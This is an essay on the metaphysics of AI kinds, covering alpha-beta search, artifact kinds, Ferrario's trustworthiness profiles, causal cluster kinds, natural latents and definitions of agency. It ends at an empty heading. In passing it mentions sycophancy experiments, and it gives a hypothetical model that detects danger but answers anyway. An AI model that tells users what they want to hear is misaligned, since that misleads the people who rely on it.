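The clearest AI example is a procedure written by hand. Suppose a program plays a game in which two sides take turns, each with *b* legal moves at every turn, and the program looks *d* moves ahead. It scores every position it can reach after *d* moves, called a *leaf*, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the program. The *minimax value* of the current position is the score the program will reach if it always chooses the best move for itself and its opponent always chooses the worst move for the program. The obvious way to find this value is to examine all *b*^*d* leaves.

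*Alpha-beta search* finds it with less work. It records the best score that the program can already guarantee itself (alpha) and the lowest score the opponent can already hold the program to (beta). It abandons a position as soon as the score there can no longer affect the result. Suppose the program has found that its first move guarantees a score of 3. It turns to its second move, and the first reply it examines leads to a score of 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 2, and the program can skip all the other replies, whatever their scores.

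This definition implies that alpha-beta search returns the minimax value, because it skips only branches that could not change that value.

The other concerns the number of leaves. To prove that the value is some number *v*, a search has to show that the program can get at least *v* and that the opponent can hold it to *v*. For the first, it is enough to fix one good move at each of the program's turns, but the search must check all *b* replies at each of the opponent's turns. If *d* is even, the opponent has *d*/2 turns, which makes *b*^(*d*/2) leaves. The second proof works the same way with the sides exchanged and needs another *b*^(*d*/2). The two proofs share one leaf, where the game ends if both sides play their fixed moves. The smallest possible total is therefore

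*b*^(*d*/2) + *b*^(*d*/2) − 1.

With ten moves at each turn and a search six moves deep, alpha-beta search examines as few as 1,000 + 1,000 − 1 = 1,999 leaves instead of 1,000,000, but only if it happens to examine the best moves first. With the worst ordering, it may have to examine the full million, though it still returns the right value.

A short statement of the alpha-beta procedure does what a real definition ought to do. It explains why the answer is correct, how fast the search can be, and why the order of moves affects its speed but not its result. These explanations hold for untested programs, in any programming language, and for draughts as much as for chess. There is also a Twin Earth case. A second program could examine every leaf and break ties in the same way, so that both programs always chose the same move. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell them apart, but the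 second program would not be running alpha-beta search, and anyone who timed the two would soon notice the difference.

The definition of alpha-beta search is a real one because people can derive so much from it. Somebody might object that it gives only a nominal essence in Locke's sense, since programmers stipulated it. But Locke would not have thought that an essence had to be one or the other. Elsewhere in the *Essay* he says that the real and nominal essences of a triangle are the same, because the features that people attach to the name are also the ones from which its other properties follow. By contrast, almost nothing follows from the definition of "footwear under $100", which people also stipulated.

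### What training leaves open

Suppose a developer wants the minimax value without the search. She trains a neural network on a million positions labelled with their correct values. On new positions, it gets 999 in 1,000 right.

A network that fits the description "trained to predict the minimax value" may still be wrong about the next position, and it need not work in any particular way. Training may have produced something like a search, a large collection of rules of thumb about exposed kings and loose pawns, or a mixture that no chess player would recognise. If the developer repeats the training from different random starting weights, she may get a different mechanism with the same score. Even if the training objective helps to define a type of model, as some people think, it describes what the developer was trying to obtain, whereas the definition of alpha-beta search describes how the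 algorithm works.

Some of the essentialist's case survives because designers still choose the architecture, and some traits follow from it. For example, we know without testing that an ordinary dense network performs the same number of operations on an easy position as on a hard one. Hand-written procedures also keep their guarantees when they contain a trained part. Many chess programs use a trained network to score the leaves of a hand-written search. If the search is pure alpha-beta, it returns the minimax value of whatever scores the network supplies, even if those scores are inaccurate. If the network overrates bishops, the search will find the best line of play according to those inaccurate scores. In practice, chess programmers usually add shortcuts that give up the guarantee for speed.

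Exact copies of a trained model are another candidate for a kind with an essence. They share every weight, and the weights explain all the behaviour that the copies have in common when they run with the same software and instructions. A tester who finds a fault in one copy can expect it in all the others, just as a chemist can expect what is true of one sample of gold to be true of the rest. But the kind is very narrow, since any fine-tuning changes the weights. A list of a hundred billion numbers is also a single property only in a weak sense, and reading it would not tell anyone why the fault occurs.

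Training may sometimes produce the same mechanism in different networks. If researchers found such a mechanism, and it explained many of the traits those networks shared, it would be a super-explanatory property that nobody had designed. People would have discovered the kind's definition, as they did with gold. Some philosophers would object that this cannot happen because networks are artifacts.

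### Whether made things form kinds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an artifact is usually defined as an object somebody made intentionally for a purpose. Doubts about whether artifacts are substances go back to Aristotle, who suggested that perhaps only things that exist by nature are.

David Wiggins is the leading modern doubter. He holds that the members of a real kind share a *principle of activity*, meaning laws that govern how they come into existence, behave and cease to exist. The processes that keep a human body alive are an example. Clocks share no such principle, because they work by "radically different kinds of mechanisms", and people call them all clocks only because they tell the time. Carrara and Vermaas (2008), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, explain that if Wiggins is right, nobody can learn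 anything about chairs in general by examining a few, except perhaps about the wood they are made of.

Wiggins's point differs from Locke's worry about the clock at Strasbourg. Locke's countryman doesn't understand the clock because he cannot see its wheels. On Wiggins's view, even if he studied every wheel, he would not learn how his neighbour's watch works.

Wiggins also complains that nothing determines when an artifact survives a change. A bicycle can be taken apart for a week and then be a bicycle again. If the owners of a ship replace its planks one at a time, and somebody builds a second ship from the old planks, both ships have a claim to be the original, and no further fact about them settles which one is.

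Soavi (2009), in *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds*, answers that natural things raise the same problems as artefacts. Wiggins counts volcanoes and rivers among the things that have a principle of activity. But a volcano, like a clock, can stop for centuries and start again, and no scientist could discover whether a river that dries up and refills is the same river. A gardener who cuts a tuber in two and grows a plant from each half faces a puzzle much like the one about the ship. Soavi concludes that Wiggins must either restrict the notion of activity to living things or loosen it enough to include volcanoes, in which case it also includes clocks. This is a good reply about survival, but the complaint that clocks have no common mechanism needs a separate answer.

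E. J. Lowe made an exception for machines because, as Ferrario (2025) reports in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the parts of a clock, an engine or a tractor work together under engineering principles, much as organs work together in an animal. Wiggins also uses clocks as an example, but his point is that no mechanism is common to all of them, so he and Lowe can both be right. Any kinds based on engineering principles are therefore likely to be narrower than "clock" and, by the same reasoning, narrower than "chess program".

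Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, draws a different contrast between artifacts and natural kinds. She argues that if a kind has natural boundaries, as gold does, everyone could be ignorant of what makes something a member, and everyone's beliefs about it could be massively wrong. This could not happen in the same way with artifacts, because the makers' own idea of the kind helps determine what belongs to it. *Artifact Concept Pluralism* quotes her condition that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if it results from a largely successful intention to make one, held by someone with a substantive idea of what such things are.

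Alpha-beta search fits this account well. Its inventors might not have known how many leaves it would examine, but they could hardly have been wrong about what it was. The developer of the chess network has the same authority over the class "networks for evaluating chess positions", but not over the mechanism her network learned, about which she and everyone else may be ignorant or badly mistaken. By Thomasson's test, a class of networks that share a learned mechanism could therefore have natural boundaries even though people made every network in it.

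*Artifact Concept Pluralism* raises the related objection to the intention view that people make some things without meaning to. A path can form because many people walk the same way, though none of them intended to make one. A learned mechanism forms in a similar way, through many small adjustments to the weights, each of which only reduces an error. We can call the network an artifact and its mechanism a natural kind of thing without contradiction. *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* argues that being an artifact and belonging to an artifact kind are independent.

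Carrara and Vermaas reply to Wiggins's complaint about clocks that if a function alone groups different mechanisms together, a kind of artifact can be defined by its function plus whatever else separates them. They call this combination *function+*, and they take their preferred additions from engineering. An *operational principle* states how an artifact's characteristic parts combine to achieve its purpose. For example, an aeroplane's wing has a sharp trailing edge and generates lift when it meets the airstream at an angle. A *normal configuration* is the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best embodies the principle, such as a car with four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front. By these standards, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock belong to different kinds, as Wiggins would want.

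The drawback is that some kinds become very narrow. Carrara and Vermaas imagine two identical lengths of metal pipe in a chemical plant. One carries fluid and the other holds part of the structure in place, so on some accounts of function they belong to different kinds. Similarly, a company that used one set of weights both to translate letters and to filter spam would own two kinds of thing. Carrara and Vermaas suggest that such results may give experts a reason to look for differences they have missed, but it is hard to imagine what they would find, at least with the pipes.

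### A profile in place of a mechanism

Ferrario uses function+ to try to show that kinds of AI system are real. He means systems that use machine-learning models, which people must retrain from time to time as circumstances change.

He starts with the function. "Prediction" is too broad, since it would put a medical risk score in the same kind as military targeting software. He therefore describes functions in the form "to predict X using Y", such as predicting a credit score from a person's financial data. Adding more detail, which can include the type of model, gives a series of narrower kinds, each inside the last.

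Ferrario then cannot find the other two parts of function+ in AI systems. He finds no operational principle that holds for all spam filters or all chat assistants, because what counts as correct functioning depends on the norms of the society that uses them. He finds no normal configuration either, since few AI systems have patents or industry standards that would define one. The argument from norms is the weaker of the two. Two countries with different fairness rules could run the same filter, because norms determine how well a filter has to work and for whom, while an operational principle is supposed to explain how its parts make it work.

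Ferrario fills the gap with a *trustworthiness profile*. This is the set of commitments, or *contracts*, that a system must keep in order to function properly where people use it. One contract might require accuracy above 90%, and another might limit false positives to 7.5% in every demographic group. Designers measure how well system *x* is doing and combine the results into a level of trustworthiness at time *t*, written τₓ(*t*). For two systems that entered service at the same time, the criterion is:

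*x* and *y* are identical as systems of a kind at time *t* if and only if both belong to that kind, they have equal trustworthiness profiles, and τₓ(*t*) = τᵧ(*t*).

Ferrario compares a system at two times in the same way to decide whether it has survived from the first to the second.

In Ferrario's toy example, the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is lower. Two spam filters with this contract that are right 99% and 91% of the time both have level 1, so they are identical. A third, at 89.9%, has level 0.5 and differs from both. Filters that are right 69% and 5% of the time are also identical, since both have level 0, although swapping the second filter's two labels would make it right 95% of the time. A finer scale would remove these particular oddities, and Ferrario leaves the choice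 of scale open.

A finer scale would not help with Ferrario's case of two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse. They use different deep-learning models and may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety, but if their overall levels are equal, they are identical as sorting robots by his criterion. Ferrario remarks that the managers, who pay different maintenance costs for the two, find this hard to accept. They have a point, since there are two machines. His criterion seems better suited to grouping equivalent systems than to counting systems.

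Ferrario's formula also conflicts with one of his own verdicts. He describes a fitness app that becomes less trustworthy because of a bug. Engineers replace its model, keep its profile and restore its original level of trustworthiness. Ferrario says that the old app did not persist, so the company may fairly sell a new one. But the profile and level are the same before and after, so if the function is also the same, his formula makes the two apps identical. He says elsewhere that a continuous path must connect the two times, which would support his verdict, but the formula does not include this requirement.

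A trustworthiness profile seems to state a standard of approval rather than an essence, because an essence should explain the other traits of the things that have it. The profile of the parcel sorters requires both to perform well enough, and their levels show that both do, but the profile doesn't specify how. Suppose one model relies on the printed address and the other on the colour of the label. They may do equally well for years, until a supplier changes its labels and one of them starts sending parcels to the wrong town. Nobody could have predicted which one from the profile.

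The criterion also separates systems that share a mechanism. If two hospitals run exact copies of a tool for detecting fractures, and one hospital sees more patients with unusual bones, the tool may be less accurate there. If the copies' levels of accuracy differ, they are not identical under the criterion, even though they have the same weights.

Ferrario's main problem is that his contracts are a poor substitute for operational principles. Carrara and Vermaas added operational principles to functions because a function doesn't specify a mechanism. Ferrario's contracts don't specify one either, and he says himself that quite different models can satisfy the same contract. Wiggins could therefore raise the same objection he raised about clocks. Ferrario also defines his kinds by function alone, and uses the rest only to decide which members are identical, so his kind of flying artifacts includes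 both aeroplanes and rockets. Carrara and Vermaas put their additions in the definition of the kind itself, where they can help answer Wiggins's objection.

A defender of Ferrario could reply that standards of approval are not merely in people's heads. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that the norms that apply to artifacts are part of reality and not just of our concepts. If she is right, being broken is a real property of a telephone, and having failed its contract may be a real property of a fracture detector. But a real property need not explain what a thing is. Carrara and Vermaas remark that having a passport, though real, doesn't tell anyone what a human being is. Similarly, a trustworthiness profile can help a hospital or a regulator decide which systems to admit without explaining what those systems are.

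A contract could come closer to defining an essence if it specified a mechanism. A hospital might require its fracture detector to respond to the line of the break and not to the marker that radiographers place beside an injured limb. Systems that satisfied this contract would succeed for the same reason, and the hospital could expect them to keep working after its staff stopped using markers. But accuracy on scans with markers could not show which systems satisfied the contract, so somebody would have to edit the scans or look inside the network.

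## The view that AI kinds are clusters with a common cause

A contract that specified a mechanism would admit only the systems that have it. Many useful classes are less strict. Most dogs bark, run on four legs and chase things, but some do none of these. Philosophers who take the middle position on kinds think such a class can still support prediction and explanation if it is a causal kind.

### Two thousand assistants

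Suppose a company runs 2,000 chat assistants. It fine-tuned 1,000 of them on transcripts from a call centre in Leeds and the rest on transcripts from one in Cork. The Leeds assistants tend to apologise before answering, quote prices in round numbers, end with a question and offer to bring in a human. Each habit appears in 90% of the Leeds assistants and 10% of the Cork ones. Within each group the habits are independent, so a Leeds assistant that apologises is no more likely than other Leeds assistants to round its prices.

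None of these four habits is a distinguishing mark, because each is missing in 100 Leeds assistants and present in 100 Cork assistants. Only about 656 Leeds assistants have all four.

A tester who doesn't know which transcripts an assistant learned from finds that it has the first three habits. About 1,000 × 0.9³ = 729 Leeds assistants have all three, but only 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1 Cork assistant does. The odds that this one belongs to the Leeds group are therefore 729 to 1, and the chance that it also has the fourth habit is

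(729/730) × 0.9 + (1/730) × 0.1 ≈ 0.90.

| Habits found so far | Odds that it is a Leeds assistant | Chance of the next habit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| one | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| two | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |
| three | 729 to 1 | 0.90 |

One missing habit would not ruin the inference. If she looked for three habits and found two, the odds would still be 9 to 1 in favour of Leeds.

Now suppose the company also gave each assistant a serial number at random. We can then sort every assistant as odd or even without dispute, but this doesn't help us predict whether it has the fourth habit. About half of the odd-numbered assistants come from each group, so the chance that one of them has the habit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, the same as before anyone read its number.

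A tester who had never heard of Leeds or Cork could still suspect that there was something to find. About 41% of the 2,000 assistants have both of any two habits, whereas only 25% would if the habits were unrelated. (Whether such a pattern shows separate groups or only differences of degree is a further statistical question.)

The arithmetic doesn't involve the transcripts, and would give the same result if the habits went together by coincidence. Slater would accept this, since he thinks a cluster of traits only has to be stable, whatever keeps it stable. Muhammad Ali Khalidi disagrees. In *Natural Kinds* (2023), he accepts that clustering alone may be enough to predict traits, but not to explain them. Knowing the cause also helps the tester judge when her predictions will stop working. If the company retrains the Leeds assistants on new transcripts, she should doubt all four habits at once.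 If each habit had its own cause, a change to one cause would give her no reason to doubt the other three.

### From types to causes

William Whewell and John Stuart Mill began the modern discussion of natural kinds in the 1840s, though neither used the phrase "natural kind". Khalidi reports that the earliest known use is by the logician John Venn, who wrongly credited the phrase to Mill.

Whewell thought that botanists identify a natural group by a *type*, an example in which the group's characters are pronounced, rather than by a definition that draws a boundary. A plant can belong to the rose family because it is closer to that family's type than to any other, even if it lacks some of the usual characters. As a test of whether a group is natural, he proposed that botanists who sort plants by one set of characters should arrive at the same arrangement as botanists who use another set.

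Mill asked how much the members of a class have in common beyond the feature used to pick them out. White things share little besides their whiteness, but naturalists had studied plants for generations without exhausting what plants have in common. Mill recommended classifying things by properties that are "causes of many other properties". But he sometimes wrote as though the properties of a kind went together as a brute fact. According to Khalidi, two critics, both named Franklin, objected in 1888 that this could not be a coincidence. They argued that if everything with two attributes also shares many others, either a causal law connects the attributes or the things have a common origin.

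Charles Sanders Peirce thought Mill's standard for real kinds was too strict. He wrote in 1901 that a class is real if its members share just one further property of lasting interest that nothing else has. By this standard, mixture-of-experts models might be a real class just because they need so little computation for their size, though Mill would have required them to share other properties too.

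Richard Boyd gave the view its best-known modern form in 1989. He called such kinds *homeostatic property clusters*, after the processes by which a living body keeps itself steady. Each member has many of the properties in the cluster, though perhaps none has all of them, and there may be no rule about how many are enough. The properties occur together because some favour the presence of others, because an underlying mechanism maintains them, or for both reasons. In a living cell, for example, the nucleus, ribosomes and mitochondria work together to keep the cell able to grow, respond and reproduce.

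An essentialist may see little left to disagree about, since every Leeds assistant learned from the Leeds transcripts, and this explains its habits and so could be called the essence of the class. Boyd does come close to agreeing with Godman and colleagues when a single cause is at work in every member. They differ more when properties only make each other more likely. Suppose that assistants that keep good notes can manage long tasks, so people give them longer tasks, and their developers respond by improving the notes. Good notes and long tasks would then tend to go together, but an assistant might have either without the other, and the assistants need not all share any further feature.

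Khalidi thinks Boyd's emphasis on mechanisms leaves out too much. As far as physicists know, an electron has no inner mechanism that produces its properties. Other classes have too many mechanisms. Chromosomes mainly determine sex in humans, but in many reptiles temperature often does, and biologists still use "male" and "female" for both. Boyd himself later wrote that not all natural kinds are homeostatic clusters.

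Khalidi therefore keeps the causes and drops the requirement of a mechanism. He credits the philosopher Carl Craver with first stating this *simple causal theory*, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009). On this theory, a mechanism may produce all of a kind's properties, one property may cause the next in a chain, or two may keep causing each other. Khalidi compares kinds to highly connected *nodes* in a causal network, points from which many effects follow. He admits that nobody has a causal explanation of why an electron's mass, charge and spin go together, but these properties explain much of what electrons do.

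This theory also gives Khalidi an answer to Wiggins, who argued that clocks are not a real kind because they share no mechanism. Some thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and others measure temperature electrically. Khalidi still counts thermostats as a kind because they all respond to the same thing and control the same thing. Knowing this, a heating engineer can predict without opening the case that a thermostat beside a hot lamp will leave the rest of the room cold, but she can't predict which part will wear out first.

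Kinds of this sort can overlap. Ice can be grouped with liquid water as the same substance or with table salt as a solid, and each grouping supports its own predictions. So the regulator, the tester and the engineer, who sorted the same six AI systems in three overlapping ways, could in principle all have found real kinds. Each would still have to show that the members of a class share causes.

### Classes that serve other aims

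Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, think that even Khalidi's theory is too restrictive, because some successful classifications aren't meant to identify causes. For example, microbiologists sort bacteria into species by several types of genetic marker. They choose these markers because the resulting groups are stable and easy to identify again, which researchers studying gut bacteria need, whether or not the markers explain anything the bacteria do.

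Ereshefsky and Reydon propose two conditions instead. A classification must achieve the aim scientists introduced it for, and its success must depend on some aspect of the world, not only on human interests and actions. The classifications of one school of biologists in the 1960s fail the first condition. The school wanted to classify organisms by overall similarity, without theoretical assumptions. But organisms resemble one another in indefinitely many ways, so the taxonomists had to choose which resemblances to count, which required theory.

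The second condition excludes only classes that depend entirely on human decisions, such as the permanent residents of Canada. It does not exclude artifacts, since a trained AI model, like a new chemical compound, can surprise the people who made it.

Khalidi answers the bacterial example by citing a critic, Lemeire, who points out that even scientists who use the scheme call it pragmatic and arbitrary. Khalidi concludes that such a scheme is not a guide to real kinds. The serial numbers also raise a difficulty if an auditor wants to divide the 2,000 assistants into two similar halves and try a new safety check on only one. Sorting them by odd and even numbers would do this because of a fact about the world, namely that the numbers are unrelated to how the assistants behave. The classification therefore seems to meet both conditions, yet knowing an assistant's class leaves the chance of the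 fourth habit at 0.50. Ereshefsky and Reydon could accept this, because the auditor wasn't trying to predict habits. But then a classification can meet their conditions without being projectible, and without anything that explains why its members are alike. Khalidi's narrower theory is the better guide to whether an AI taxonomy explains its classes.

### Concepts that two observers must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of the cluster idea. They start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two observers could make identical predictions while using quite different concepts. They ask when one observer can be certain that her concept has a counterpart in the other's thinking.

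A *latent variable* is something an observer uses to explain what she sees without observing it directly, as the tester uses an assistant's call centre. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that she does observe. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

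For example, in the companion essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing more about one picture by studying the other.

Earlier versions of the theory had a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that an observer could still recover the latent after leaving out any one part. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as all 1,000. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* explains that the weaker condition is more general but gives weak numerical guarantees. The stronger condition requires that an observer can recover the latent from any single part, as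 a thermometer anywhere in a bucket of still water gives the temperature of the whole. With only two parts, the conditions are the same, because leaving out one part means relying on the other.

The call centres come close to meeting both conditions. Suppose the assistants have eighteen habits instead of four, with the same probabilities, and the tester divides the habits into two sets of nine. The call centre satisfies mediation, since the habits are independent within each group. A tester who guesses the call centre from one habit will be wrong 10% of the time, but one who goes by the majority of nine will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Either set alone is therefore almost enough to identify the call centre, much as Whewell's test requires. Serial numbers fail both conditions. Among odd-numbered assistants, the first nine habits still help to predict the other nine, and no number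 of habits will show whether a serial number is odd.

A natural latent can also summarise a whole class. A single dog might have three legs, so one dog isn't enough to work out the general features of dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore takes the parts to be large random sets of dogs, perhaps 1,000 in each. Each set gives about the same estimate of how many legs dogs usually have. If the dogs in different sets are independent given such general facts, those facts are a natural latent. Somebody who has studied some dogs can expect the same facts to hold for the rest, though any one dog may be an exception to some of them.

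Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts. It also assumes that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

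The "if" half has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always agree. But given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

For the "only if" half, Bob may use all of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows all of X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He may also use X₂ instead. Alice can be certain of recovering her latent in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

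Bob's latent may contain more than Alice's. If he records both the call centre and the colour of the office carpet, she can recover her classification from his, but not the reverse. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept even if they name it differently.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell show that someone who knew the exact bias would then have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

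These results don't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Three flips of a biased coin don't have one. Although the flips are independent given the bias, the bias can't be worked out from a single flip. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that no single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog. The reply concedes that the strong redundancy condition is wrong for most everyday concepts, and that the weak one is too weak, since people can still recognise a dog with many atoms missing.

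For AI taxonomies, the assumption about shared predictions is the hardest to meet. Two teams that study hallucination may test different models on different questions, and they often won't know whether they would assign the same probabilities to the next result. The theorem applies to them only if they would. The conditions also don't mention causes, so a latent might be natural without having produced the pattern.

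### Where one mechanism ends

Craver raises the main objection to Boyd's version. He argues that human convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He therefore doubts that Boyd's view is objective enough to settle scientific disputes about what the kinds are.

Suppose a chat model refuses dangerous requests because some of its components detect the danger and others generate the refusal. An engineer could count these components as one mechanism or two. If they are one, a model that detects the danger but answers anyway has a damaged version of that mechanism. If they are two, the same model has an intact detection mechanism and belongs in a class with a filter that detects dangerous requests but never generates replies.

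Deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type raises a similar problem. Two models might recognise danger by the same general method but use quite different numbers of components, so their mechanisms would match in a rough description and differ in a detailed one. The problem is close to Locke's question about the watches, and it arises for real systems in experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

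The simple causal theory, which Craver's own paper describes, avoids part of this difficulty because it does not require a kind to have a mechanism, so the kind's boundary need not follow one. But the boundary of a network of causes can be just as unclear. Khalidi grants that there is often no definite answer to how much of a network must be present for something to belong to a kind. He regards this vagueness as a feature of the world that any theory of kinds must accept.

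Khalidi also argues that a classification can reflect an interest and still be real, since people may be interested in finding out how things are really grouped. Ereshefsky and Reydon go further and let the aim of a classification determine which facts it must depend on. Someone who wants to know which models will refuse dangerous requests has to consider both sets of components, while someone building a filter needs only the set that recognises danger. They may draw different boundaries, but whether disabling the first set stops the refusals doesn't depend on their aims.

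The view that AI kinds are clusters with a common cause is a good answer to the charge that such kinds are invented, but it doesn't provide a neutral way to settle disputes about what belongs to them. Two engineers may agree on the causal facts and still disagree about whether a model belongs to the class.

The natural-latent conditions don't remove the choice either, because somebody has to decide what counts as a part. Three single flips of a coin have no natural latent, but two batches of 500 flips do. The choice often matters little, though. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observes that many ways of dividing a system typically give approximately the same latent. A physicist can divide a gas into quite different chunks and still get the same temperature, provided the chunks are large and far enough apart. An engineer could test an AI class similarly, by moving the boundary of the supposed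 mechanism and checking whether the same models remain in the class. If the membership changes every time, the taxonomy's developers should say which purpose their boundary serves, since people with other purposes will need a different one.

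## Whether all agents share a defining property

People often use the word "agent" without a particular mechanism in mind. They have applied it to thermostats, chess programs and language models that book train tickets, which work in quite different ways. If these all belong to one kind, they must share a property that makes each of them an agent and explains what else they have in common.

### Five designs in a textbook

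Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the best-known taxonomy of agents in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They count as an agent anything that people can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. They remark that one could even view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when somebody types 2 + 2, though this would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

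They then sort agents by design. A *simple reflex agent* follows rules that link its current input to an action. A *model-based* agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. A *goal-based* agent works out where its actions would lead and chooses those that reach a goal. A *utility-based* agent scores the possible outcomes so it can weigh one goal against another. A *learning agent* also has a component that improves its choices with experience.

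These definitions support some predictions. Suppose a simple reflex vacuum cleaner has a dirt sensor but can't tell which of two rooms it is in. Whenever the floor is clean, it receives the same input, so it always makes the same move. If that move is "go left" and it is already in the left-hand room, it will push against the wall forever. The definition explains why this is true of every vacuum cleaner with that design.

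The definitions don't predict how well an agent will perform, what goals it will have or what it will do when its model of the world is wrong. The five types also overlap. An agent of any of the other four types can also be a learning agent, and a chess program that needs only the current position counts as a simple reflex agent, but if it searches ahead it is also a goal-based one. Even a perfect definition of each type would not show what all five have in common, since the general definition of an agent also covers a calculator.

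Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed narrower definitions, which differ on whether some ordinary systems are agents. Three such systems are a thermostat that switches a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, a chess program that runs alpha-beta search with fixed rules and a fixed way of scoring positions, and a travel assistant. The travel assistant consists of a language model with fixed weights, tools for finding and booking trains, and a file of notes that the model rereads before each step.

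### A test for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that gives its action for each situation) if its actions had different effects. A rock might happen to be the right size to reduce the flow through a pipe as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

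Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, 0.30. An experimenter now changes the world and gives the mouse time to learn. If the cheese is usually on the left, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will change direction. It should also change direction if the floor becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

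The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is adapting *for* by breaking the links between causes and effects. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The cheese is the goal, because the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location only when its choice of direction no longer affects anything.

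Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under two strong assumptions: the experimenter can alter every relevant part of the world in ways the system can learn about, and the system always responds in the best way available. Without those assumptions, the procedure may label something as a decision when it isn't one.

The thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the device on whenever the room is cold, even if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. They take the same view of a policy that no longer changes after training. By this reasoning the chess program is not an agent either, because it would go on protecting its king even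 if the players agreed that whoever loses their king wins.

The travel assistant, by contrast, can adapt, even though its weights are just as fixed. If the "confirm" button on a booking site starts cancelling tickets, the assistant presses it, reads the cancellation notice, makes a note and tries something else. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a similar system for business records. The system changes one field in a record, looks for changes it did not make, and writes down a rule, for example that changing the quantity also changes the total. It can later refine or retire the rule without anyone updating the language model. Without its notes and the results from its tools, the travel assistant would press the wrong button every time.

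The definition supports predictions. An engineer who finds that the travel assistant adapts to get a ticket booked can expect it to look for another route if she blocks one, perhaps a route she hasn't thought of. But the tendency to adapt also needs explaining. Calling sugar soluble, for example, doesn't identify the molecular structure that makes it dissolve. If mice, firms and travel assistants adapt for different internal reasons, then "system that would adapt", like "clock", groups things that work in different ways.

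### Modelling what has not happened

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if the agent took one action or another. Davoody Beni intends this definition to cover both living and artificial agents, and calls the property super-explanatory, Godman and colleagues' term for a single property that causes many of a kind's other traits.

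Such models could well explain a good deal. A system that can predict the results of actions it has never tried can avoid a trap it has never fallen into, find a detour when its usual route is blocked, and take up a new goal without relearning everything.

But some systems meet this definition and fail the adaptation test, while others do the reverse. The chess program calculates what would follow from thousands of moves it never makes, so it has counterfactual models, at least of chess, but it fails the adaptation test. Another program might choose between two levers, staying with one while it gives a reward and switching when it doesn't. If the left lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the right one 10%, the program will choose the left 90% of the time. If somebody swaps the two rates, it will soon choose the right 90% of the time. It adapts to the effects of its actions without ever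 estimating what the other lever would give.

A defender of either definition may be right that the awkward case is not an agent, but someone would need to show that the remaining members share more traits than the excluded ones do. Nobody has done this for both definitions on the same set of systems. "Makes counterfactual models" also describes a function, and a brain and an alpha-beta search probably perform it by different means. It is not even clear whether the travel assistant performs it. The assistant may write "the 8:15 would miss the connection" before choosing the 7:50, but to tell whether the prediction affected the choice, one would have to alter the prediction and see whether the choice changed.

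### Four choices behind each verdict

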